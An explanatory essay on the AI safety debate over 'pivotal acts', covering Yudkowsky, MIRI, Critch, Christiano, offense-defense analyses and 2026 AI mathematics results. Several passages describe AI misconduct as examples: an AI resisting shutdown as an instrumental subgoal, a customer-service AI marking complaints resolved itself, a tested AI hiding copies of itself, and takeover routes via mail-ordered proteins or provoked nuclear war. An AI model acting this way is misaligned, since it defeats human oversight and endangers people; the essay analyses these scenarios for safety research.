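# Pivotal acts: using the first superhuman AI to stop all the others

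## The danger the plan is meant to answer

In writing on AI safety, a pivotal act is a single large action by which the first developer of very powerful AI would stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. His usual example is an AI that destroys every GPU in the world, the chips companies use to train and run modern AI. He does not recommend this, but uses it to convey roughly how much power a pivotal act would require. Some people who take the idea seriously think humanity has no other way to avoid catastrophe, while others think that planning such an act makes catastrophe more likely. Both groups agree on much about the danger itself, and their dispute is hard to understand without knowing what that danger is.

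### AGI, superhuman systems and alignment

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. A system that could keep a company's books and plan a chemistry experiment, both as well as a professional, would come close.

A superhuman system outperforms the best people at a task, so people cannot easily check its work. According to Yudkowsky's June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, DeepMind's program AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying human games. A professional looking at one of its stranger moves could not have said on the spot whether it was a blunder or a discovery, but could at least have waited for the end of the game to find out.

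An AI is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend, including in situations it was not trained on. Suppose a company trains a customer-service AI by rewarding it whenever a complaint is marked as resolved. The AI might learn to solve people's problems, or it might learn to get complaints marked as resolved, and nobody could tell which during training. If the company then gives it write access to the complaints database, an AI that learned to solve problems will keep solving them, but one that learned to get complaints marked as resolved will start marking them itself.

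Yudkowsky's standard for alignment is low. He wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that did its one large task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He claims that present techniques will not meet even that standard. He attributes most of the difficulty to the lack of second chances, because once a system is capable enough to kill everyone, a mistake leaves nobody to learn from it. He thinks people would work out the answer within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries.

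If an AI turns out to have the wrong aims, the natural remedy is to switch it off and retrain it. On Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI, Yudkowsky argued that almost any goal implies subgoals such as rapid self-improvement and refusing to shut down. Suppose an AI runs a port and its sole aim is to get ships unloaded on time. Even if it has no fear of death or grudge against its operators, a plan that prevents them from switching it off serves that aim better, because ships would wait while it was off. The argument is about which plans serve a goal, and it does not establish that any given AI will work this out or act on it.

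People new to the subject find it hardest to believe that a disobedient program could kill everybody. In Yudkowsky's standard scenario, an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the products in a beaker. The mixture assembles itself into a microscopic factory, which builds machines that spread through the atmosphere and enter people's bodies. He offers this as a lower bound, because he expects something much smarter than its human opponents to find a better method than they can imagine. A reader who doubts the nanotechnology can substitute an engineered disease without changing the structure of the argument, which depends on the claim that some such route exists and that a capable enough system would find it.

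### The acute risk period

On this view, even if one developer gets all of this right and builds an AGI that does what it should, its customers are still in danger, because an unsafe AGI built by anyone endangers everybody. An airline, by contrast, can protect its passengers by maintaining its own planes well, whatever other airlines do.

The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could build an AI that destroys humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. A safe AI that merely sits in a data centre does not end this period. Yudkowsky compares it to a sponge, which is about as safe as an object can be, but making one would not stop Facebook AI Research, Meta's laboratory and his stock example of a careless competitor, from destroying the world six months later. He argues that restraint among the leading developers would not end the period either. If they all agreed to hold off,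 chips and published algorithms would keep improving, and steadily weaker actors would become able to build such an AI. The agreement would delay the danger, but would remove it only if progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide.

Yudkowsky set out the concept in the Arbital entry *Pivotal act*, where he compares the situation to dealing from a deck of cards. A few of the cards are aces, which stand for superintelligences, red for good and black for disastrous. The rest are AIs that don't decide the outcome, such as voice assistants, chess players and stock-trading programs. Someone keeps dealing until an ace turns up, and a long run of harmless cards has no bearing on the colour of that ace. Only a card that stops the deal, or drastically changes the mix of aces left in the deck, alters the game, and a pivotal act is meant to be such a card.

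The metaphor depends on the assumption that a single black ace ends the game. If many well-behaved AIs were already in use when an unsafe one appeared, and they could detect and contain it, a black ace would be one serious accident among others, and the acute risk period might fade out over years without a decisive act. Much of the disagreement over pivotal acts is about whether this is a realistic hope.

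### How the idea developed

Yudkowsky first used "pivotal" for any event that would make an enormous difference a billion years later, including the destruction of humanity. Alignment researchers kept finding that they had no word for only the actions that would secure a good outcome, and by late 2021 they had narrowed the term to good events that disrupt the current situation.

In April 2017, MIRI reported in *2017 Updates and Strategy* that its senior staff now expected AGI sooner than before, partly because AlphaGo had beaten top Go players without any great conceptual breakthrough. Their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035. They also planned to write about "task-directed AGI", meaning AI that carries out particular assigned jobs, and about ways to limit the scope of its work.

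MIRI (2017) gave a fuller account in a December fundraising appeal, which started from a good long-run future and worked backwards, asking at each stage what would most likely lead there. It argued that humanity should not rush to lock in any one idea of the ideal future, so it needs a stable period in which to think. That period can only begin once the acute risk period ends. Ending the acute risk period takes some technology that reduces the risk, and the most likely way to get one soon enough is to have AGI carry out a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. Somebody must therefore build what MIRI called a minimal aligned AGI, an aligned system with no more capability than the tasks require, since each extra capability makes alignment harder. The builder would need tight security, trustworthy command and a long enough lead over rivals to spend time on safety. It would also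 need to understand its system's internal workings in detail, which MIRI thought possible only if researchers steered early towards designs that could be understood this way. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all these conditions.

Some readers took the list for MIRI's own plan to build AGI. Others read "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned" and concluded that MIRI was advising developers to do as little safety work as they could get away with. Both misreadings still turn up. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered them in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. He explained that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen if things went well, and that MIRI advised developers to over-engineer for safety and also keep the system's capabilities to the bare minimum.

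Later disagreement is mostly about one step in the argument, the expectation that a single project will use AGI to end the acute risk period. MIRI held this expectation less firmly than its critics sometimes suppose. In a footnote, it said that other paths to a good outcome were less probable but still likely enough to deserve some of the world's effort.

The term stayed within a small circle for some years. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, one participant in these debates recalled hearing people discuss it only from 2020 onward, and far more after MIRI released a series of written conversations in 2021. This participant thought most people had picked up the term from context and never read the Arbital entry.

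The first of those conversations, in September 2021, was between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo suggested that the pivotal act might be to have an AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He thought both were more dangerous than designing microscopic machines, so a developer who could have an AI do them safely should carry out an easier pivotal act first. Ngo also had the intuition that an AI could become far better than any human at proving theorems without acquiring goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was underestimating how much proving theorems has in common with other skills, including manipulating people.

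In April 2022 Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, published the first of two replies to this way of thinking. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* criticizes the plan of using AGI to "forcibly shut down all other AGI projects". By force Critch meant methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication, such as hacking into competitors' systems and destroying their data, or sending out tiny robots to find and wreck AI hardware. He argued that an institution with such an intention does harm well before it acts on it.

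Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* followed in June and gave the argument its best-known form. He wrote that while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it for an act powerful enough to stop all the others, and that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not perform such an act. He also wrote that every pivotal act he knew of was outside the Overton window, the range of policies considered politically acceptable, and that he expected this to remain true.

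Critch's second reply, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, appeared on 17 June. He granted the point about weak AI and agreed that humanity needs a large change of course. But he rejected the idea of getting the whole change from one company, person or machine when several states and companies could each bring about part of it. His example was a worldwide system of secure networks and electromagnetic-pulse devices that would shut down any hardware apparently running rogue AI. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would control such a system and what violence its builders would use on countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening these things are, and he thought Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague. The following year MIRI turned towards policy work, though it still hoped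 to end the acute risk period.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

When Critch and Yudkowsky had this exchange, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had developed with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two bodies that support Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, certified the result the next day. The formal proof runs to about 17 million lines, and the Fields medallist James Maynard observed that no human yet fully understands it. In September OpenAI had claimed that one of its models helped to solve another famous problem, Navier–Stokes, though *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved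 the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) notes that this set off a controversy about credit. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, called AI research much less intellectually demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis. He warned that AI could soon automate that research and improve itself without human help, and said that choices made over the next twelve months would set humanity's course.

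Wang's inference is less certain than the achievement he draws it from. A computer can check a proof line by line, but nothing comparable exists for most of what an AI researcher does. Alpöge also says he steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The proof does not settle the argument between Ngo and Yudkowsky either, since Claude is a general-purpose model and Ngo had in mind a system that might understand little besides mathematics. Yudkowsky's Arbital entry lists proving the Riemann hypothesis and curing cancer among the events that would leave the acute risk period unchanged.

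## What counts as a pivotal act

On Arbital, Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. This excludes benefits that a later catastrophe would wipe out. A cure for cancer would save millions of people a year, but it would not change the final outcome if an unsafe superintelligence killed everyone a decade afterwards. Yudkowsky lists the cure among events that fall short, remarking that it is "good for you, but it didn't resolve the alignment problem". His list also includes making a billion dollars on the stock market.

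### Why the definition is narrow

Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term. According to the companion entry *guarded definition*, people guard a term when they expect others to stretch it, and they consider stretching it unusually rude. In the entry's example, Alice argues that shoppers are part of nature, so their supermarket choices are natural selection and an evolutionary biology programme should fund her study of them. Bob and his fellow researchers switch to "ecologically natural selection" for what birds do in the wild. If Alice then argues that supermarkets are ecologically natural too, Bob is left without a term for what he means.

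In AI safety, Yudkowsky expects the pressure to stretch the term to come from people looking for grants. Suppose a funder worried about extinction offers money for "AI safety". Making something smarter than its makers safe is very hard, and a researcher may work on it for years and fail, whereas the same researcher knows how to finish a paper on robotic lorries putting drivers out of work. The applicant can still connect that paper to extinction by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI. Each link might hold, but driver unemployment is one of a great many influences on growth, and growth is one of many on relations between countries, so driver unemployment would have very little effect on the risk of extinction. Yudkowsky's test is whether an action changes the odds by itself or is only one of many small influences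 on them.

The older usage of "pivotal act" also covered disasters. Destroying the world is much easier than saving it, so including both made it hard to ask how difficult pivotal acts tend to be. Since November 2021 the entry has used "existential catastrophe" for the bad events, "pivotal act" for the good ones and "astronomically significant event" for both.

The deck of cards illustrates how large a good change must be to count as pivotal. A card that raises the share of red aces, the good superintelligences, from 10% to 90% is pivotal, even though the dealing goes on and the next ace could still be black. Yudkowsky writes that a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. He also imagines a joker that prevents any ace from ever appearing. It would settle humanity's future, but he does not call it good, presumably because it would rule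 out the red aces along with the black. His list of possible pivotal acts includes preventing all hostile superintelligences, with the proviso that in the "nice case" the prevention is temporary and the collateral damage acceptable.

### Three senses of the term

People use "pivotal act" in at least three ways. Arbital's sense is the widest and covers any action that decisively improves humanity's chances. Others mean an action that frees alignment researchers from the pressure of competing projects. Critch used the term more narrowly still in his 2022 criticism of pivotal act intentions, to mean using AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force.

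An action can fit one of these senses but not the others. If alignment researchers could suddenly think thousands of times faster, they would no longer have to rush because of competition, even though nobody had interfered with a competitor. Bombing every chip factory in the world would be forcible, but one participant in these debates rated it only borderline on Arbital's definition. Existing chips would keep working, and somebody would rebuild the factories.

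One online argument shows how much effort the ambiguity can waste. A writer imagined a "pivotal act" in which an AI shut down every unauthorised project. The writer argued that even this might not give people much time, because pressures inside the winning project could still force it to launch a far more powerful AI before anyone had worked out what that AI should aim at. A critic replied that an act that doesn't provide ample time is, by definition, not pivotal. Someone else pointed out that Arbital's main example doesn't guarantee ample time either. The writer changed the post's title. The wording got much more attention than the interesting question, which was whether stopping the competition would leave people enough time to choose well.

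The confusion causes more trouble in the argument over Critch's essay. Critch objects to hacking, sabotage and threats, but a reader who has Arbital's sense in mind will assume he opposes any attempt at a decisive change of course, when he thinks humanity needs one. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Someone who uses "pivotal act" in both senses can go from the claim that humanity needs a decisive improvement to the claim that one company must disable everyone else's hardware, without noticing that the second claim needs its own argument.

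Some people also call any delay of a few years or decades pivotal. One defender of the strict usage replied that a delay counts only if there is a plan for using it. If somebody had a plan that would succeed provided humanity survived for six years after the first AGI, a six-year delay would be enough. He preferred acts that let people wait as long as they need, because forecasts of how long it takes to do something new are often wrong.

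### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

Discussions of pivotal acts often also use the term "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Such an advantage is a position, and its holder may never use it. The United States may have held one in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs, but it did not try to dominate the world. Some readers of the book think it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Others doubt it, since the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory and army.

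A pivotal act does not always require such an advantage. Researchers who solved alignment and shared the solution freely might transform humanity's chances without being able to dominate anyone. But shutting down every other AI project against its owners' will seems to require something close to the advantage Bostrom described.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that people hardly noticed, or a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. Bostrom thought a good singleton could prevent arms races that separate states cannot stop, but that a bad one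 would be worse than a bad state, because no neighbour would be left to overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better way to live.

A singleton is a lasting arrangement that may be terrible, while a pivotal act is an event and is good by definition. But people can make new chips and rewrite lost programs, so an organisation that stops everyone else from building AGI must be able to stop them again. An organisation with that power already has much of what Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires.

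### Uploads, enhanced people and world government

Yudkowsky's most detailed example of a pivotal act is uploading, which means scanning a person's brain and running it as software. He imagines developers who have an AI that can build molecular machines but have barred it from modelling human minds in detail. The AI builds a scanner, and its operators upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives them about 27 years of thinking per calendar day. This does not save the world, because the researchers still have to solve alignment and might fail. Yudkowsky counts it as pivotal because they were previously racing everyone else at the same speed and now have practically unlimited time to check their work.

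The example assumes that alignment research is mostly thinking. If the research also requires training large AI systems and seeing what they do, the uploads would spend most of their 27 years waiting for computers that run no faster than before. It would then be much less clear that the odds had changed enough.

Human intelligence enhancement qualifies only in a strong form. Yudkowsky's list of possible pivotal acts includes enhancement that makes the best enhanced people "qualitatively and significantly smarter" than the smartest unenhanced ones. He says an expensive treatment that adds five IQ points, and works unreliably on people who are already very clever, falls short. He rates a widespread gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 as borderline. That therapy would probably improve human welfare more than a handful of geniuses would, but he seems to think alignment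 depends on what the smartest people can do. Smarter people might also build unsafe AGI sooner, so the effect of enhancement would depend on who got it and what they worked on.

A unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies is also borderline, although it could well be a singleton. Monitoring would prevent disaster only as long as inspectors found every secret project, and these would become easier to hide as chips got cheaper. The government would still need either a solution to alignment or a permanent ban. Whether its founding was pivotal would depend on how people used the extra time, which nobody could know when it was founded.

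### An AI that only proves theorems

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue about an AI that is safe because it can do almost nothing. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. When Bob objects that its goals might go wrong, she seals it in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, runs it inside three layers of simulation and limits its answers to a few bits. Bob replies that if she asks it which of two policies is better for the world, even a one-bit answer could lead her to a bad outcome. In the end the AI may only produce proofs of theorems that people have chosen beforehand, in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. A checking program outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if not, and thermite destroys everything else.

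Bob agrees that this might work, but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, and he asks how that would save the world. She says the machine could put mathematics two centuries ahead. Bob answers that if MIRI had always had such a box, certain fields would be decades ahead, but its own alignment research would have gained a week or a month, because most of that work is thinking up the theorems. When Alice offers to let the AI suggest theorems, Bob worries that it would smuggle something dangerous into the design of later AIs.

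*pivotal acts using an unaligned agi*, written by a reader of *AGI Ruin*, proposes a way to get more useful output from a boxed AI. If engineers could state mathematically what a microscopic machine must do, they could ask the AI whether any design of a given length satisfies the specification, then whether one exists that begins with a 0, and so on, with each answer fixing one more digit. A design a million binary digits long would take about a million questions. If they require the shortest design, and the first in dictionary order when there is a tie, the AI cannot influence which design comes out. It can back up a "yes" by showing the checker a design. To back up a "no", it must prove that none exists, and for this the post relies on interactive proofs, in which a simple checker sends random challenges to a powerful but untrusted prover.

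The post rates theorem proving, software design and code-breaking as probably not pivotal on their own. Designing microscopic machines would be pivotal, but it is unclear whether anyone could write the specification. The post also describes a potentially fatal obstacle, which is that the AI could guide its operators towards a plan of its choosing by answering only some of their questions.

Part of Alice's machine now exists. AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom Math, translates a problem into Lean and writes a proof, and a separate program checks every step. In May the company said five leading journals had accepted its proofs, in articles written by people (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in October (The Indian Express, *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from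 unreleased frontier AI model*).

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came closest to what Alice proposed, since mathematicians accepted it without being able to follow it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers put the statement of the hypothesis in its own file, used two programs to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, and ran the proof through several independently written checkers. This is good evidence that people can rely on a proof from a system they do not trust, provided they have written the question down correctly. But the checks don't show that the accompanying prose is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for the Navier–Stokes problem does not match its paper, although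 Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution.

The systems behind these proofs were not in sealed boxes, and people kept the proofs to study them. Even with that extra freedom, the proofs have not ended the race between developers or given OpenAI or Anthropic a way to stop the other. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it started using its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems worth $1 million each, only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars on the computing.

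Yudkowsky still thinks the Riemann result matters a great deal. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that he called it the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the announcement to a private company revealing a million tons of enriched uranium. That is consistent with his list, because a warning of danger does not remove the danger. According to the same article, nobody knows whether this mathematical ability will speed up AI research.

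### The dispute over the term

Some researchers would rather abandon the term. In 2022 one critic argued that it creates an artificial gap in a continuous range of actions and encourages people to imagine heroic ones. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of protection that stop failures from spreading. An armed squad that stormed the control room at Chernobyl could have prevented the disaster, but nobody would design a safety programme around such a raid. The critic also asked for examples of pivotal acts from the past three billion years. He expected parts of alignment to become worth paying for as AI grew more powerful, since aligned systems may work better. He thought this incentive would not be enough by itself, but that together with others it might change the course of events without any single moment that looked decisive at the time.

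A defender of pivotal acts replied that rules of thumb about complex systems can't be used to determine whether AGI is an exception, and that people who rely on them will die if it is. The lack of past examples proves little about a technology with no precedent. He suspected that pivotal acts seem harder than gradual improvement only because their advocates describe them concretely enough to reveal the difficulties.

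The critic has a point about the gap. Forty projects that each raised the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point would take it from 50% to 90%, yet Arbital's definition excludes them all, and it doesn't show that one project with an enormous effect is easier to find. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody would need the category if people could put solid numbers on how much each project helps. But they can't, and without a strict term anyone can claim a percentage point, even for the paper on lorry drivers. That is a good reason for funders to be strict about what counts, but a poor reason to believe that safety will come from one act.

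Other complaints were about the etiquette of using the term. One reader stopped partway through the Arbital entry, annoyed by the idea that it would be rude for strangers to misuse a word that perhaps half a dozen people at MIRI had defined among themselves. Another suggested that a duller name, such as "gigayear benefit", would need less protection from misuse because nobody else would want to use it. A more sympathetic participant, who was unsure about the whole idea, thought that people who reject it should stop using the term rather than water it down. He had seen many plans that sounded helpful, but thought that many of them, even combined, would not get humanity out of the acute risk period.

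## The argument that the first developer must stop the others

Critch wrote in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that he had heard dozens of people defend pivotal acts with much the same three-step argument. First, AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully. Second, if the first group to build AGI makes a safe one but lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. Third, the first group should therefore use its AGI to make weapons that destroy the others' hardware, such as drones carrying small electromagnetic-pulse charges. Critch accepted the first two steps but said that the third does not follow from them.

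He is right about that. A developer could agree with both steps and decide to warn governments or to build defences instead. Getting from the second step to the third takes further assumptions, and Yudkowsky supplies most of them in *AGI Ruin*. With the gaps filled, the argument runs:

1. A superhuman AI that is not aligned would probably cause a catastrophe.
2. One developer's safe AI does not protect the world from another developer's unsafe one.
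3. Other developers will be able to build a dangerous AI soon after the first.
4. Only a powerful AI can stop them in time.
5. Nobody else will stop them.
6. Using that AI to stop them is less risky than leaving them alone.

Therefore the first developer should use its AI to stop the others.

### Facts, forecasts and what depends on them

Nobody can look up whether any of these premises is true. Premises 1 and 2 are the closest to factual claims, because they are about what certain machines could do, whoever built them, and experiments on weaker systems provide some evidence about them. Premises 3 and 5 are forecasts about how fast competitors will catch up and whether governments will step in. Premise 4 is partly factual, since no company today could shut down every AI project against its owners' will, and partly a forecast of what future tools will make possible. Premise 6 compares two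 forecasts and adds a moral judgement, because the developer would expose everybody to one danger to spare them another.

If each of the six premises has an 80% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is about 26%. They aren't really independent. A sudden jump in AI capabilities would make premises 2 and 5 both more likely, because there would be less time to prepare defences and less time for governments to react. But the calculation is a useful check on an argument in which each step sounds plausible.

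Premise 1 has support from some of Yudkowsky's critics. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a partial response to *AGI Ruin*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control if incredibly powerful unaligned AI were running on a server farm somewhere. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives a reason to doubt that AI would threaten human control quickly. It argues that AI changes the world when people turn new methods into applications and adopt them across the economy, and that each stage has a speed limit. If so, institutions may have time to adapt. An unaligned AI could still do serious harm, but the case for one drastic act would lose its urgency.

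If premise 3 is false and the first developer stays many years ahead, it can spend those years on alignment and on persuading other people of the danger. Premise 4 could be false because ordinary means such as treaties are enough, in which case nobody needs a dangerous AI to stop the other projects. It could also be false because even a powerful AI could not stop everyone, and then building one to do so would add a risk without removing any. If premise 5 is false, as Critch believes, somebody should stop the dangerous projects, but it need not be an AI company. The worst case is the one in which only premise 6 is false. Unsafe projects would be catching up, nobody would be stopping them, and the first developer's own AI would be too untrustworthy to use, so there might be no good option.

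### Whether a safe AI could protect everyone

A commenter on Critch's essay questioned premise 2, which implies that an aligned AGI with an eighteen-month head start could not save the world from an unaligned one that escapes from a careless rival's laboratory. The commenter argued that by then the leading project could have developed vaccines against new viruses, promised to shut down any AI that tried to harm many people, and helped rivals make agreements they could trust. Its advantages in research and in the market might also let it grow faster than its competitors without attacking anyone. The commenter added that shutting down an AI after it attacks breaks far fewer norms than shutting down every project in advance.

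Christiano similarly thinks aligned AI can shorten the dangerous period by speeding up alignment research, by demonstrating the danger convincingly, and by consuming the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. Free energy here means unclaimed opportunities, such as badly secured computers or profitable work that nobody else can yet do. He also expects that before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier systems will either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research. In the second case, an escaped AI would face a much better equipped world than today's. Christiano says he states his disagreements mostly without argument, and he concedes a point to Yudkowsky that weakens this one. He expects AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world within years, possibly within months, which leaves little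 time to use up the free energy.

In the LessWrong post *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) compared attack and defence one domain at a time. They rated biology as strongly favouring attackers at present and computer security as moderately favouring them. They were unsure about mass persuasion and competition for economic resources, and thought physical defence depended on context. They call these ratings speculative, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that also finds attackers ahead in biosecurity, and warns that AI may widen the gap.

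A lead in most domains may not be enough. Defenders usually hope that if they combine several imperfect defences, one will catch what another misses. The "single domain theorem" of otto.barten and Martin holds that this fails if an attacker can win in just one domain and that victory is sufficient for takeover. The theorem is nearly true by definition, so its importance depends on whether such a domain exists and how capable an AI would have to be to win there. They leave both questions open, but suggest that an incredibly deadly bioweapon might qualify.

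They also point out that a defensive AI would have to obey the law. A private security company could protect its clients' servers but could legally do little beyond that. A police force could act only after a crime and only on its own territory. An army could act abroad but would risk starting a war. A hostile AI could steal money, use it to hire people, and copy itself onto any machine it broke into. This is a problem for Christiano's idea, because theft is a profitable opportunity that a law-abiding AI cannot take first. But a defender can make theft harder by repairing the systems that thieves exploit, and it would have other advantages, such as public credibility and help from the authorities.

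The same analysis includes an invented case in which an AI called LogiCore-7 passes its safety tests, then hides copies of itself in connected systems. Separate monitors notice odd network traffic and unusual use of computing power, and officials isolate the AI before it can do much. The case illustrates layered defence, but its outcome depends on the AI leaving traces that people can recognise. Seth Herd, who writes about AI strategy, commented that defences like these would work against AGI but not against an AI that could invent and plan at a truly superhuman level, so they might gain months or years. He recommended Steven Byrnes's essay "What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?" for its discussion of nuclear weapons, which he considers the biggest risk. An AI that could provoke a nuclear war would not have to invent anything, and stockpiled vaccines would not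 protect people from it.

### Whether anyone could deter an AI

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a preprint from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) observe that deterrence requires an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. They think a highly capable AI outside human control is unlikely to fit this description. Once such an AI could copy itself and secure its own computing power, even military force might not work against it.

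*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that a society that can withstand attacks may discourage an AI from attempting a takeover by making one harder to plan. The AI must also believe that people would use drastic measures to contain it. Some of those measures could do catastrophic damage to the society using them, so the threat is credible only if people have prepared to survive the consequences.

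The two positions are compatible, because an AI that doesn't mind punishment may still drop a plan that it expects to fail. But expecting to fail won't deter an AI that wants to survive and expects its makers to delete it, since it has little to lose by trying. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom otto.barten and Martin quote, says a model due for replacement within months may have to "go rogue as soon as it has any chance of beating us". Defenders have a better chance of stopping such attempts if they come early, while the AI is still weak.

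Extortion is a harder case. An unaligned AI might threaten to kill millions of people unless the safe AI gives up control, and only the safe AI would care about the victims. The commenter who proposed defence thought that a safe AI could deter such threats by committing to severe retaliation, or could refuse to trade the whole future for those lives. Both policies seem reasonable, but neither protects the people an unaligned AI kills to show that it is serious.

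People could also use a safe AI as a weapon. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd imagines AGI spreading after alignment is solved, with each system obeying its owner. He argues that whoever attacks first will probably win, by hiding while their AGI rapidly improves its intelligence and weapons, and that nobody will get a later chance to punish them. A few vicious owners would then be enough to cause disaster. Deterrence might restrain a government that has cities to lose, but according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it does not apply to terrorists, so if they get advanced AI, defenders will need a separate countermeasure for each weapon, and for some weapons there may not be one.

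Deterrence between states might at least slow AI development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts this as an advantage, because it leaves more time to solve the technical problems. But a state that needs its AI to defeat a rival's has a reason to train it to seek power, which makes the AI more dangerous to everyone. The size of this effect is unclear, since states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway.

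### How much a defender would need to control

A successful defence depends on the leader staying ahead. The commenter on Critch's essay later conceded that a careful developer spends time and money on safety, and that less cautious projects might overtake it. Customers and allies who prefer a careful leader could offset some of this disadvantage, but the commenter could not say whether they would offset all of it.

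The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes a possible "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but not yet capable enough to disempower humanity. He is not sure that people will be able to benefit from it, especially for long. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* gives one reason for doubt. Developers would have to stop at an AI that can do research by itself but is not yet much more competent than people, and progress might be gradual up to that point and then jump.

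A lead over individuals looks easier to keep. One participant in the debate expects governments and companies to stay so far ahead of individuals that they could contain a dangerous home-built AI after it appeared, by exposing its plans and denying it resources. That is plausible if the AI needs many resources to do great harm, but much less plausible if it only needs to make one pathogen.

Thorough defence might also require a great deal of control. *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* gives the example of an AI guarding his home. The AI could not just wait for attacks, because a hostile AI could cut off the electricity or destroy its processor with a laser. To guard the house properly, it would have to monitor and control far more of the world than the house itself, perhaps all of it. A developer that defended everybody this way would have about as much power as one that had disabled all its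 rivals.

Some useful defences need far less control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions monitoring DNA synthesis, which could reduce some biological risks at small cost. Good screening might block the route in Yudkowsky's scenario, where the AI orders its proteins by email. He expects a superhuman AI to find another route, and it is hard to see how anyone could test this safely.

Premises 2 and 4 are also in some tension. The AI in premise 4 can find and disable every competing project on Earth while the owners resist. An AI that capable ought to be good at finding and containing a rogue AI too. A defender of the argument can reply that data centres are large and stay in one place, while an attack may come from anywhere and needs to succeed only once. This reply is good as long as building dangerous AI takes a large data centre. It becomes weaker if, as Yudkowsky expects, the computing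 power required keeps falling, because the projects would then be hard to find too.

Premise 2 is too strong as a general rule. A developer with a lead of several years could probably stop many attacks by weaker systems, though it seems most vulnerable to biological attacks. The premise is much more convincing when the lead is short or the unsafe AI is about as capable as the safe one.

### Needing a pivotal act and planning one

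Yudkowsky believes that some pivotal act is necessary, but he does not advise any company to burn all GPUs. He thinks the system would be needlessly difficult to align, because its machines would have to hunt for GPUs in a very complicated open environment. In *AGI Ruin*, he writes that the example mildly overestimates the power a pivotal act requires. If it didn't, he says, burning all GPUs would be the correct answer and he could not deny advocating it. So he rejects this act because he expects an easier one to be enough.

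He also uses the example to test alignment proposals, asking how each would help to align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He says many proposals turn out to produce a system that is too weak to do this or that would not be easy to align.

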